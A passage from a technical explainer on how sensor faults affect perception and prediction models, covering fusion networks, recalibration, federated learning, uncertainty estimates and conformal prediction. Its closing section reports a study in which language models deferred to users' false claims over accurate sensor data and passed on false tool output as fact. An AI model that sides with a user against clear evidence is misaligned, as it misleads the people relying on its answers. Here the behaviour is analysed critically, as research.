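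When a sensor is missing, SB-BEVFusion skips the averaging step and passes on the other sensor's features alone. A separate check has to detect that the sensor is missing. That is easy if the data stop arriving, but a lidar with a fogged window still sends points. The network keeps averaging them in unless a check such as those described earlier rejects the lidar.

A network's training examples largely determine which sensor failures it can handle. Zhang and colleagues' network, Grace-BEV, scored 32.8 when tested without lidar if a quarter of its training examples had lacked lidar data, but only 5.2 if all of them had included it. When they removed lidar data from half the examples and camera data from none, the score without cameras fell from 63.6 to 34.8.

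### Keeping the sensors apart

Another remedy is late fusion, in which each sensor has its own detector and software combines their lists of objects. Baidu's Apollo software works this way. A corrupted lidar can add false objects or miss real ones, but it can't change the camera's detections. The separate lists also let a monitor compare the sensors, which is much harder after a network has mixed their features.

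The drawback is that each detector may discard weak evidence before the lists are combined. Suppose that 5% of the places a car examines contain a pedestrian, and that the camera and lidar detectors each give the same place a 40% chance of containing one. If each detector reports only objects above 50%, neither reports the pedestrian. But raising the chance from 5% to 40% multiplies the odds by (0.4/0.6)/(0.05/0.95), or 12.7. If the sensors' errors are independent, together they multiply the odds by 160, and the chance of a pedestrian is 89%.

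Designers can reduce this loss by passing on low-confidence detections, but the software that combines them then needs well-calibrated probabilities from both detectors. Running two complete detectors also takes more computing power than running one.

### Shifting weight away from a failing sensor

Grace-BEV tries to keep the accuracy of early fusion and still have a usable backup. It builds two versions of the camera features. Version A uses lidar to place them in the grid, and version B uses only the images. A small network called a router examines the average and maximum of the lidar features and outputs a coefficient α between 0 and 1. The combined camera features are:

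F = α·A + (1 − α)·B

A second component then multiplies every camera and lidar feature by a learned weight between 0 and 1, so it can suppress lidar features that look corrupted. The table compares mAP before and after Zhang and colleagues added these components to BEVFusion.

| Condition | BEVFusion | Grace-BEV |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors healthy | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| Four lidar beams left | 41.2 | 46.9 |
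| Lidar sees only 120° in front | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| Lidar reflections from objects fail at a rate of 0.5 | 34.3 | 59.9 |
| No lidar | 0.0 | 32.8 |
| No cameras | 56.2 | 63.6 |

The improvement requires little extra computation when the car is running. The extra parts add 1.2 million parameters to about 41 million and raise processing time from 40.76 to 40.81 milliseconds on a data-centre processor. Training is more demanding. Zhang and colleagues first trained the camera branch alone, then the router and the feature weights with the rest of the network frozen, and finally adjusted everything together. When they trained the whole network together from the start, it scored 41.6 with both sensors and 4.8 without lidar.

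Without lidar, Grace-BEV scored 32.8, almost the same as the camera-only detector's 32.6. The design therefore restores camera-only performance, which is less than half of normal performance. In the same comparison, MEFormer, which has about twice as many parameters, scored 41.0 without lidar and 70.5 with both sensors.

The average α fell from 0.81 with healthy sensors to about 0.49 with no lidar. Zhang and colleagues state that α is a mixing coefficient trained to improve detection, not a calibrated estimate of reliability. Its values for healthy and degraded lidar overlap substantially, so an alarm based on α alone would either miss many faults or often go off when the lidar was working. By contrast, the weights in a classical filter come from stated error variances that engineers can check.

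The results without lidar are also hard to reconcile. If every point cloud is empty, the router should receive much the same input and output nearly the same α, about 0.49. Yet when Zhang and colleagues fixed α at 0.5 in the same trained network, the score was 24.1, compared with 32.8 when the router set α. With α fixed at 0, the network used only version B and scored 31.6. Most of the performance without lidar therefore comes from a camera branch that works without it, and the router's contribution is less certain.

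A simple formula that set α from the density of lidar points achieved much of the learned router's benefit over a fixed α. Across five kinds of sensor failure, the router averaged 48.9 mAP, the formula 45.1, and a fixed α of 0.5 averaged 35.5. An engineer can read the formula and predict what it will do when half the lidar points disappear, which may be worth a loss of 3.8 mAP.

### Recalibrating while driving

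Software can sometimes correct misalignment, unlike the loss of a sensor. Online recalibration estimates the sensors' relative position and orientation from ordinary driving data by finding the values that make the camera and lidar data fit together. *BEVCALIB* (2025) does this with a neural network that compares the sensors' data in a bird's-eye view. It reports a tenfold improvement over the best earlier method whose results could be reproduced. The tests used two driving datasets and indoor recordings in which the sensors' relative position changed.

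If a knock turns a bracket that holds a camera and a lidar, the two sensors can stay aligned with each other but not with the vehicle. Comparing the lidar data with the vehicle's motion can reveal this. When a car drives straight ahead, stationary objects should appear to move straight back. If the lidar points 1° to one side, they also appear to drift sideways, by 17 cm for every 10 m driven. *FlowCalib* (2026) uses the apparent motion of lidar points to detect this kind of misalignment.

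Recalibration and bias estimation can also conceal a fault inside a sensor. *Agreement Is Not Accuracy* (2026) examines errors in a lidar's vertical angles that are hidden by the estimated camera-lidar alignment. If a lidar reports every beam 0.5° too high, the software can make the two sensors match by tilting the lidar's assumed mounting by the same amount relative to the camera. If the system treats the lidar as the reference, the error carries over to the camera data, and both sensors place an object 50 m away about 0.44 m too high.

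A safer design limits how far the software can change the alignment on its own and records every correction. A large or sudden change should prompt an inspection, because it may mean a mount has come loose and will move again.

### Degraded images and a busy computer

A network that can handle a bad sensor must still finish on time, on a computer it shares with the car's planning and control software. *Belief-Space Perception Routing under Coupled Sensor Faults and Compute Contention* (Roy, Aggarwal and Yin, 2026) considers what happens when a sensor degrades and computing time runs short together, for example when rough ground throws mud on the lens and also increases the controller's computing load. The software, published in August 2026, chooses between four versions of a camera detector, from a large network with detailed images to a small one with coarse images. It picks the most accurate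 version predicted to meet the deadline.

The software estimates the probability f that the camera is faulty from blur, lighting and blocked areas, and the probability c that the computer is overloaded from recent processing times. It then combines them:

p = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − κ·f)

The constant κ, about 0.8 in the tests, sets how strongly a camera fault counts as a warning of overload. If c is 0.2 and f is 0.5, p is 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52, so the software becomes much more likely to choose a faster detector.

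On recordings from real vehicles, this lowered the share of missed deadlines by 1.1 to 9.4 percentage points in six conditions, although the result for snow was not statistically significant. The largest reduction was in fog, from 42.3% to 32.9%. The faster detectors agreed less often with the largest one, so the gain in speed came with some loss of accuracy. A two-line threshold rule worked as well as the formula.

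The recordings were real, but Roy and colleagues had scheduled the computer overload to coincide with the camera faults. They then looked for a link between workload and camera faults in eight bad-weather recordings, using three measures of workload. After correcting for multiple tests and repeating the measurement, they found no link in any of the 24 tests, and the benefit disappeared when the overload followed the measured workload. The method may still help on a vehicle where the link exists, and developers can check their own logs for the link before adopting the method.

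### Masking a fault is not finding it

All these networks are designed to keep producing good boxes when a sensor degrades. None of the remedies that change the fusion network alerts the car to a sensor failure or identifies the failed sensor. Without lidar, Grace-BEV still outputs a list of objects, but its mAP falls from 68.3 to 32.8. If the planning software receives only that list, the car may keep driving at the same speed while the network misses many more objects.

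As with the fusion methods described earlier, the loss of a backup sensor can go unnoticed, perhaps until a foggy night when the system needs it. The system therefore needs a separate fault detector that works on the raw data from each sensor, and a record of which sensors the current output depends on. Engineers should test that detector on its own, because a high mAP under faults does not show whether the faults set off an alarm.

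The value of these tests also depends on how realistic the simulated faults are. Grace-BEV was trained with empty point clouds and black images, and two of its main tests used the same faults. It also did well with a narrow lidar view and missing reflections, which are partial forms of lidar loss. It gained between 1 and 7 points in the simulated weather, which was unlike any fault in its training.

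Real faults can be messier than simulated ones. A camera may repeat an old frame that still looks sharp, and moisture behind a cracked lens may change the image by the hour. Roy and colleagues found that their fault detector mistook flickering raindrops for a lasting fault because it smoothed over the gaps between them. Benchmarks such as *MultiCorrupt* are useful for comparing networks under identical conditions, but their scores don't predict how often a particular car will miss a pedestrian in real snow.

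### Faults in the training data

A model trained on a faulty sensor's readings can retain what it learned from them even after the sensor is replaced. *Federated Unlearning Framework for Digital Twin–Based Aviation Health Monitoring Under Sensor Drift* (Kabashkin, 2025) simulated this problem in a fleet of 30 aircraft that trained a shared model to predict faults. The aircraft used federated learning, in which each one trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changed parameters to a server. The server averages the parameters and returns the new model to the fleet, and the process repeats. The server can't check the raw readings because it never receives them.

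From the 21st round, the hydraulic pressure sensor on one aircraft began to drift. By round 50 it read 3,450 psi (pounds per square inch) when the true pressure was 3,000, an error of 15%. The shared model learned to classify high readings as normal. By round 40, its recall for hydraulic faults (the share of real faults it caught) had fallen from 91.1% to 78.3% across the whole fleet, including the 29 aircraft with healthy sensors.

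At round 50, unusual parameter updates and a maintenance report identified the sensor. The server then removed that aircraft's contributions from rounds 21 to 49 and recalculated the averages, which raised recall to 89.6%. The repair was incomplete, probably in part because the other aircraft had trained from the contaminated model during those rounds, so their own updates contained traces of the drift. The repair was possible only because the server had stored every aircraft's updates and someone had worked out when the drift began.

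The size of the effect should be treated with caution. The experiments were simulations that used synthetic and semi-real data, and one aircraft in 30 contributes little to an average. In a second experiment, Kabashkin corrupted six of the 30 aircraft with drift, noise, false labels and misleading data, and recall fell from 90.4% to 75.5%, only slightly further than with a single drifting sensor. The reported changes in missed faults are also inconsistent with the recall figures. A fall in recall from 91.1% to 78.3% raises the share of missed faults from 8.9% to 21.7%, an increase of 144%, but the paper reports 34%.

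The second experiment also tested prevention with a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values before averaging. This kept recall at 80.5% without anyone having to identify the corrupted aircraft. Removing the corrupted aircraft's updates afterwards gave 87.6% recall, and retraining with only the healthy aircraft gave 90.2% but took much more computing time.

Adams, DeCollo and colleagues, in *The Impact of Sensor Faults on Condition Monitoring of a Hydraulic Actuator*, found that sensor faults reduced accuracy much less on data from a real hydraulic test rig with 17 sensors. They trained models to recognise worn parts, adding noise or a constant offset to the training data but leaving the test data clean. A fault in one sensor generally had no effect on accuracy, no matter how large the fault was. But they averaged the results over all 17 choices of faulty sensor, so a 17-point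 loss from one critical sensor would appear as a one-point loss.

When several sensors were faulty, accuracy depended on the models' inputs. An offset shifts the mean of a sensor's signal without changing its variance, while noise adds its own variance to the signal and barely changes the mean. Models that used only means lost accuracy quickly as offsets spread to more sensors, but tolerated noise in more than ten sensors. Models that used both means and variances lost accuracy more slowly under either fault. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, also lost less accuracy than single trees. Redundant inputs probably explain much of the difference from Kabashkin's result, since a model with 17 sensors on one machine can often get the same information from another sensor when one is faulty.

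### Why validation can miss the problem

Developers normally hold back part of their data as a validation set and measure the model's errors on it. If the held-back data come from the same faulty sensor as the training data, the model can score well because it has learned the fault.

Suppose a gauge always reads 15% high, normal pressure is 3,000 psi, and anything below 2,600 psi is dangerously low. The gauge shows these two values as 3,450 and 2,990, so a model trained on its readings learns to raise an alarm below 2,990. The model makes no mistakes on validation data from the same gauge. When a technician fits an accurate gauge, normal pressure is only 10 psi above the alarm level, and small fluctuations set off false alarms. A model trained on accurate gauges and then used with this one is more dangerous, because it would not raise an alarm until the true pressure fell below 2,600/1.15,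 or 2,261 psi.

The problem is worse when the faulty sensor also supplies the labels for training and validation. For example, developers may train a network to estimate distance from camera images, using lidar measurements as the labels. If the lidar overestimates every distance by 2 m, the network learns to do the same. The validation labels contain the same error, so validation does not detect it, and collecting more images with the same lidar would not change that.

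Both studies of hydraulic systems could measure the damage because they tested their models on clean data. Operators of a real fleet have to obtain such data deliberately. Holding back all the data from some vehicles, instead of a random share from every vehicle, can expose a fault that affects only one device, but not an error shared by all sensors of the same model, like the 40% overestimate of the PurpleAir sensors. To detect a shared error, some of the validation readings have to come from a reference instrument. A monitor that watches the neural network in use also needs reference readings in its baseline data, because otherwise it may miss the original fault, as Gopinath and colleagues point out.

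## What a model's own uncertainty says about its inputs

Many neural networks output an estimate of their own uncertainty with each prediction. This estimate often rises when sensor readings get noisier or differ from the training data, so it can help detect some faults. However, it usually doesn't change when a reading is biased but still resembles the training data. A system that relies on the estimate alone to detect faults can therefore keep making wrong predictions with low estimated uncertainty for as long as the bias lasts.

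### Noise and lack of knowledge

Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data. If a range sensor has 1 m of noise, a network that receives one reading at a time can't estimate the distance perfectly, no matter how long it trains. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. A network trained only on dry roads may misjudge distances in snow, and training on snowy roads would reduce that uncertainty.

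The usual methods for estimating a network's uncertainty assess how well the training data determine the prediction for a given input. They take the input as correct, so they don't estimate the error caused by an unknown sensor bias.

A classifier's ordinary confidence score is a poor measure of either kind of uncertainty. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but Fraunhofer's *Uncertainties we can rely on* warns against treating them as probabilities. A network trained only on dogs and domestic cats may well label a jaguar a cat with very high confidence. Gopinath and colleagues cite several studies in which classifiers stayed confident on unfamiliar data.

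### A network that outputs a variance

To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, designers give the network two outputs, a prediction μ and the logarithm of a variance, s = log σ². For each training example with true value y, they minimise this loss:

L = ½·[(y − μ)²·e^(−s) + s]

The first term penalises large errors, but less so when the predicted variance is large. The second term penalises large variances, so the network can't minimise the loss by always predicting a large variance. If a prediction is off by 2 m, the loss is 2.0 with a predicted variance of 1 m², 1.19 with 4 m² and 1.51 with 16 m². The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, which here is 4 m². The network can't predict each individual error, so it learns to output the average squared error for each kind of input.

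After training, the variance therefore reflects how large the errors were on similar inputs. If blurred images led to large errors, a new blurred image will get a large variance. But if a range sensor starts to read 5 m too long, it reports a true distance of 55 m as 60 m, and the network outputs the variance it learned for 60 m. That may be slightly higher or lower than the variance for 55 m, but the difference doesn't reflect the fault.

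### Ensembles

Designers can estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several networks on the same data from different random starting points. They run every network on each input, average the predictions and use the spread as the uncertainty. If five networks predict 59.8, 60.1, 60.0, 60.2 and 59.9 m, the standard deviation is 0.14 m. On an unfamiliar scene they might predict 48, 71, 60, 55 and 66 m, which still average 60 m but have a standard deviation of 8.1 m. The spread is larger because the training data constrain the networks' predictions on familiar inputs but not elsewhere.

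Monte Carlo dropout, a method that needs less compute, runs one network many times with different parts switched off at random. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) found that the method's uncertainty estimates stayed fairly uniform across the input space, when they should have been higher for inputs farther from the training data.

A biased reading of 60 m resembles the training data of every network in the ensemble, so all five agree on the wrong distance. Networks can also share errors of their own. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), ten networks were trained to imitate detailed simulations of a car's bumper beam in a crash. On two of the five test crashes, nine of the networks agreed to within 2.4 to 3.7 mm, but they shared an error that put the correct value outside their band at nearly every time step. *Position*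 (2025), a paper on the limits of epistemic uncertainty estimates, describes the same effect in a small synthetic example. Where the networks shared a systematic error, the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty stayed low, and its aleatoric uncertainty was too high even though the data had almost no noise.

### Out-of-distribution scores

An out-of-distribution score measures how far an input lies from the training data. The simplest version for a single input subtracts the training average from the input and divides by the training standard deviation. If the training distances average 50 m with a standard deviation of 20 m, the true distance of 55 m scores 0.25 and the biased reading of 60 m scores 0.5, both well within the normal range.

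A score can detect sensor bias better if the network receives readings from two sensors and the score accounts for how they normally vary together. It then works like the innovation test. If lidar and radar each have 1 m of noise, a 5 m bias in one raises the score, unless the other shares the bias.

The effect can also be hard to detect in a large network. A common score, the squared Mahalanobis distance, averages 100 for healthy data with 100 features and typically varies by about 14. The 5 m disagreement adds about 12.5, which is less than that normal variation, although a direct comparison of the two sensors would flag it at the 1% level. Many of the telemetry anomaly detectors described earlier also measure departures from normal data.

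Model uncertainty is sometimes used as the score instead. *Trust Issues* (2020) tested this on medical records and concluded that uncertainty did not reliably detect unfamiliar patients.

An unfamiliar input is also not always dangerous. Gopinath and colleagues describe a study that therefore monitored the safety requirement itself, such as a minimum distance, instead of relying on out-of-distribution detection.

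### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns any model's predictions into intervals with a chosen coverage. Suppose a network estimates the gap to the car ahead, and engineers have 99 cases with known distances that the network did not train on. They find the 90th smallest absolute error. If it is 1.6 m, every new prediction gets an interval of ±1.6 m.

If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely, the new case's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the old ones. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, so the interval has 90% coverage. No other assumption about the network or the distribution of errors is needed.

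The 90% is an average over all cases, so it can hide a poor result for a minority, just as the average error in the pulse-oximeter tests can. Coverage could be 95% for 85% of a hospital's patients and only 62% for the rest.

A sensor bias violates the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. Suppose the network's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m, so the 90% interval is ±1.645 m. A radar fault then adds 2 m to every prediction. The interval stays as wide as before, but it now contains the true distance only 36% of the time, when the random error lies between −3.645 and −0.355 m.

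| Bias in the prediction | Real coverage of the ±1.645 m interval | Half-width needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 90% | 1.64 m |
| 1 m | 74% | 2.28 m |
| 2 m | 36% | 3.28 m |
| 3 m | 9% | 4.28 m |

Losses this large also occur with real data. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease. With a target of 90%, coverage was 80% to 98% on patients from the original dataset and 21% to 25% on patients from another. The two groups differed in many ways, so this was a much broader change than a faulty sensor would cause.

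### Adapting the intervals

Engineers can sometimes restore coverage by giving more weight to the old cases that most resemble the new ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, note that this works only if the relation between inputs and answers has stayed the same. A sensor bias changes that relation. Their own method instead adjusts the intervals after each prediction:

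α(t+1) = α(t) + γ·(α − err(t))

Here α is the target miss rate, α(t) is the rate the software currently uses to set the interval, and err(t) is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 if it didn't. The step size γ was 0.005 in the paper's experiments. With a target of 10%, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at 10% however the data change.

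With the 2 m bias, the correction would need about 55 predictions to bring α(t) from 0.1 to near zero. At ten predictions a second, that takes about 5.5 seconds, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 165 m with intervals that are too narrow. The formal guarantee limits the gap between the average miss rate and the target to 181/T after T predictions, so the gap is certain to be within one percentage point only after 18,100 predictions, or about half an hour.

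The method can also reach its target with useless intervals. The largest of the 99 original errors would typically be about 2.7 m, but the biased system needs 3.28 m. If the software keeps using the old list, it compensates by sometimes issuing an infinitely wide interval. *OmniST* (2026), a forecasting system for sensor networks, instead sets the basic width from recent errors and uses the adaptive rule as a correction. This kept coverage near its target most reliably, but made the intervals wider.

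### Where the truth comes from

To compute err(t), the software needs the true value soon after each prediction. Gibbs and Candès tested their method on stock-market volatility, where market data provide the true value. A car has no comparable source of true distances, and a glucose monitor receives a true value only when the wearer does a blood test.

The method fails when the sensor being checked also supplies the ground truth. Suppose the software predicts an interval for the next radar reading and counts a hit if the reading falls inside it. The 2 m bias is in both the prediction and the reading, so it cancels out. The adaptive rule makes no correction because the software records 90% coverage, even though the interval contains the real distance only 36% of the time.

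Random errors in the reference do less harm. If the reference has 1 m of independent noise, the errors appear to have a standard deviation of 1.41 m, so the interval widens to ±2.33 m and contains the true distance 98% of the time. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern in several experiments. One used labels from single annotators to set an image classifier's prediction sets. These annotators disagreed with the majority of about 50 people on roughly 5% of the images, and coverage of the majority's label rose from 90% to about 93%.

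In simulations by Einbinder and colleagues, coverage fell below the target when the label errors were always positive or pulled every label towards the average. They conclude that users need to correct for label noise only in pathological cases, which is too optimistic for sensors because errors in one direction are among the most common sensor faults. However, the shortfall from positive errors disappeared when they trained the model on clean data and used the biased labels only to set the intervals.

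Some methods use no true values. Aytin, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Conjugate Aggregation*, combine several air-quality sensors and set the intervals using samples drawn from the model. They warn that a model that is wrong but self-consistent can still show the intended coverage. On one set of real sensors, these intervals covered a reference instrument's readings 81% of the time, against a target of 90%.

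### Tests with corrupted inputs

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), an early large benchmark, compared uncertainty methods for classifiers on data that differed from the training data. More recent experiments have used sensor faults.

*Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (De Lucas Alvarez, Laux and colleagues, 2026) tested both a variance output and an ensemble on simulated satellite data. The satellite's gyroscope measured rotation with a small bias, which made the calculated orientation drift by about 30° over each 3.2-hour recording. Star trackers measure orientation without drift but with more noise. The network received one second of data from a gyroscope and two star trackers and predicted how to correct the gyroscope. On healthy data, an interval of two standard deviations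 around the prediction contained the true correction 94.8% of the time, close to the ideal of about 95%.

They then added correlated noise, vibration, extra gyroscope bias and frozen star-tracker readings, at three levels of severity. The variance output rose with severity, but its values for healthy and faulty data overlapped, and the intervals became too wide. Disagreement among five networks separated healthy from faulty data more clearly.

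This doesn't show that an ensemble detects bias, because each level combined bias with the other faults. The paper also describes the faulty data as absent from training but mentions retraining the ensembles on that data, so it is unclear how unfamiliar the faults were. The network barely used the star trackers, the only inputs that could have revealed a new gyroscope bias.

*Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) added random noise of 2%, 4% and 6% to the temperature and load readings of a model that predicts how insulation degrades. Aleatoric uncertainty rose with the noise, while epistemic uncertainty did not clearly increase. Other systems may respond differently, so engineers have to test both as fault signals on their own system.

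Intervals can also be too narrow before any fault occurs. *Physics-Informed Sequential Reconstruction of Scanning Probe Microscopy Images with Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) tested a method for repairing damaged microscope images on 54 cases. The method's nominal 95% intervals covered 72% of the corrupted pixels and 74% of the clean ones. Adjusting the interval widths using 54 other cases with known answers raised coverage to 91% and 92%. The adjustment worked because both sets of cases came from the same archive.

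Conventional estimators have similar problems. *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* (2026) explains that robot engineers often tune the stated sensor variances until the robot performs well, so the variances no longer describe the sensors. When the software also estimates sensor biases, it can adjust those estimates to make the readings fit a wrong position, and still report a small uncertainty. *Credible Uncertainty Quantification under Noise and System Model Mismatch* (Yan, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) presents tests that distinguish incorrect noise settings from a biased model, with 80% to 100% accuracy in simulations.

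None of these experiments isolates the most important case, a constant bias in an otherwise normal reading. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) provides a design for such a test. It adds one fault at a time to a model's inputs and compares the forecast with the true future state. The paper scores only forecasting error, but the same procedure could measure how often the model's intervals contain the true state.

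### Passing sensor error through the model

If engineers know how noisy a sensor is, they can calculate how much that noise affects the model's output. For a small input error, the output changes by the error times the slope of the model at that point. For one input, the total variance is approximately:

Var(output) = slope²·σ² + model variance

Suppose a network predicts a car's braking distance from its speed. At 30 m/s it predicts 75 m, and each extra metre per second adds about 5 m. Speed sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s therefore contributes a standard deviation of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 m to the predicted distance. If the model's own standard deviation is 1 m, the total is √(2.5² + 1²) = 2.7 m. A system that reported only the model's uncertainty would understate the total uncertainty by almost two-thirds.

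With several inputs, the software uses the slope for each one and the covariances between their errors. Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, derived formulas for a common type of network and found that a straight-line approximation stayed accurate even for large input errors. The alternative is to run the model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and measure the spread of the outputs, as *Single vs. Multiple Branches in DeepONet and S-DeepONet* (2025) does. This needs no formula but takes more computing time.

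*Uncertainty Quantification in Calibration and Simulation of Thermo-Chemical Curing of Epoxy Resins* (2026) found that a physical model strongly underestimated its uncertainty unless the calculation included the uncertainty of its inputs. But if a network with a variance output was trained on noisy inputs, its learned variance already includes their usual noise, and adding the sensor's variance would count that noise twice.

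The calculation covers only the errors someone has specified. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) assumes that input errors average zero, which excludes a known offset. If the speed sensor reads 1 m/s too low, the predicted braking distance is about 5 m too short, but the reported uncertainty is still 2.7 m. Engineers can allow for a possible bias by treating it as another source of variance. If they know only that it lies within ±1 m/s, its standard uncertainty is 1/√3 = 0.58 m/s. This contributes 2.9 m of uncertainty to the braking distance and raises the combined uncertainty to 3.9 m.

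Sensors can supply some uncertainty figures themselves. *Digital Methods to Quantify Sensor Output Uncertainty in Real Time* (2025) describes a way for a sensor to calculate the uncertainty caused by rounding its stored calibration parameters. In one example, using 48% more memory for the parameters reduced the uncertainty measures by 75%. The method does not detect drift that occurs after calibration.

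### Giving the model each sensor's quality

A model can also use sensor quality to improve the prediction itself. Suppose a tank's temperature averages 20 °C with a standard deviation of 3 °C, and a thermometer reads 26 °C. If the thermometer's noise is 1 °C, the best estimate is 25.4 °C. If the noise is 3 °C, the best estimate is 23 °C, because a large part of the difference from 20 °C is probably noise. A network that receives only the reading must give the same answer in both cases. In the Kalman filter simulation by Mortada and colleagues, using the noise level of every reading halved the mean squared error.

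A false quality figure increases error here, as it does in sensor fusion. If the thermometer has 3 °C of noise but its data sheet lists 1 °C, the typical error rises from 2.1 to 2.7 °C.

Aytin and colleagues' network estimates each sensor's scale, bias and noise from the data, without a reference instrument, and how they vary with conditions such as humidity. With two different types of particle sensor in Antwerp, its typical error was 5.5 µg/m³, compared with 7.2 for a simple average. With sensors of the same type at one site, the two errors were almost equal, at 2.57 and 2.60.

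The network has to treat one sensor as free of scale error and bias, as weather forecasting does with its anchor observations. In Antwerp, choosing the worse sensor as the anchor raised the typical error to 10.2 µg/m³, well above the error of the simple average. Choosing the anchor therefore still requires outside evidence about which sensor to trust.

### What uncertainty estimates are good for

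Uncertainty estimates are most useful when faults visibly degrade the input. Suppose 10% of a camera's images are blurred, and a detector is wrong on 30% of those and 1% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 3.9%. If it abstains on blurred images, its error rate on the remaining images is 1%, but the system then needs a safe way to handle the blurred ones. With a noisy range sensor, the model can widen the interval around its distance estimate or wait for more readings, since averaging four independent readings halves the noise. If a network outputs only its best guess, the system has no basis for taking any of these steps.

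The same detector would not abstain if its camera had turned half a degree on its mount, because the images would still be sharp. Low uncertainty is therefore no evidence that the sensor is accurate, and it should not override a failed comparison with another sensor.

A few independent reference measurements can reveal a bias that the model's own uncertainty can't. If the model's 90% intervals are accurate, about 2 of 20 reference values should fall outside them. With the 2 m bias, about 13 would. An alarm triggered by six or more misses would catch this bias more than 99.9% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 1% when the intervals are accurate.

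## Language models that read sensor data

A large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, takes in sensor readings as text mixed with instructions, logs and people's remarks, whereas the networks described so far take in readings as numbers. Developers use language models to interpret data from wearables and smart homes, diagnose faults in computer systems and supervise controllers. In tests, these models have ignored accurate sensor data because a person contradicted it, and have passed on false data from software tools as fact.

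### Readings as text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are short fragments from a fixed list. An acceleration of 0.2801 might become "0", ".", "280" and "1". The model therefore has to learn from examples that 9.9 and 10.1 are close in value, although they look different as text. Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, cite earlier research which found that this splitting makes models lose information about the relative size of numbers.

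Converting readings to text also easily loses information, since a line such as "temp: 68" contains no unit, noise level or calibration date unless someone adds them. In a Kalman filter, an engineer can calculate a reading's weight from the stated variances. A language model has no such setting, so the weight it gives a sensor or a user's remark is hidden, and depends on what the model learned in training and on how the text presents each source.

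### When a user contradicts the sensor

Zhang and colleagues built 252 conflicts between sensor data and a user's claim, and tested four models with 4 to 35 billion parameters on them. For example, a smartwatch's motion data might show that its wearer is walking while the wearer says, "I'm sitting at my desk." Each question had four possible answers. The sensor data supported the correct answer, and the user's claim supported a wrong one.

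Of the 252 conflicts, 144 were about recognising an activity (576 tests across the four models). These activity conflicts used 14 motion features as raw numbers, with labels such as "tBodyAcc-mean()-X". Another 48 used smart-home event logs that included room names, and 60 used health data with plain labels and personal baselines, such as a resting heart rate of 95 in someone whose normal rate is 65. The table gives the range across models.

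| Data | Sensor's answer | User's answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity, raw numbers | 0–1.6% | 90–100% | 0–8.8% |
| Smart home, event logs | 8.3–37.5% | 62.5–91.7% | 0–6.2% |
| Health, labelled values | 5–55% | 0–15% | 30–83.3% |

The paper's text gives 88.8% as the lowest rate of deference to the user on activity recognition, but its table shows that the least deferential model chose the user's answer 90% of the time. The 88.8% figure is the difference between that rate and how often the model chose the sensor's answer.

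Zhang and colleagues call this behaviour authority inversion. The largest model did no better than the smallest on raw numbers, although it chose the sensor's answer more often on event logs. Training to please users can't fully explain authority inversion, because one of the four models, Llama 3.1, was a base version without that training.

Deference was much weaker on the health data, but the models did not necessarily use the sensors well, since Llama chose neither source's answer in 83% of those cases. The health questions also differed from the others in subject, so the format may not explain the whole change. Rewriting the same sensor data as descriptions is a cleaner test. This raised Llama's accuracy over all the conflicts from 4.0% to 15.5%, but Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, stayed at 15.1%.

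To explain the deference, Zhang and colleagues examined the list of 2,048 to 4,096 numbers that each model holds just before answering. Changes to this list affect the choice among four answers only if they lie along a few directions. The researchers measured how much of the change caused by sensor data, and by user claims, lay along those directions. On activity recognition, the ratio was 0.027 to 0.080 for sensor data and 0.066 to 0.165 for user claims. A random change to 4,096 numbers would give a ratio of about √(4/4095), or 0.031.

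They conclude that numerical sensor data do not affect the decision at all. That fits Llama's score of 0.027, but the other three models scored about 1.4 to 2.4 times the score expected from random lists of the same length.

### A correction that scores like guessing

Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct the models' behaviour. Their method runs a model once with both sources and once with only the question, then blends internal values from the second run into the late layers of the first, where the user's claim has the most influence. On the two models they tried, accuracy on activity recognition rose from 0–1.6% to 21.9–27.5%.

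Guessing among four answers would give 25% accuracy. Scores should fall near that level if the blending removed the influence of both sources and left the model to answer from the question alone. Llama's scores support this explanation, falling between 21.9% and 25% on every dataset. When the models received sensor data without any contradicting claim, the correction lowered their accuracy from 28.6–40.5% to 23–29%. The method therefore suppresses the false claim without getting the model to use the sensor data.

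A model that gets at most 40.5% right on sensor data alone can barely interpret the data. Deferring to the user would then be sensible if users were usually right, but in this benchmark they were always wrong.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real sensors fail, but argue that a model should at least be able to use an accurate one. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it doesn't test whether a model can tell when to distrust a sensor, because a model that believed every sensor would get a perfect score. The researchers also generated the readings from statistical distributions instead of recording them, wrote the claims from templates and kept the answer options in a fixed order. All four models were small by 2026 standards, so the percentages may not hold for current frontier models.

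### Believing a wrong source

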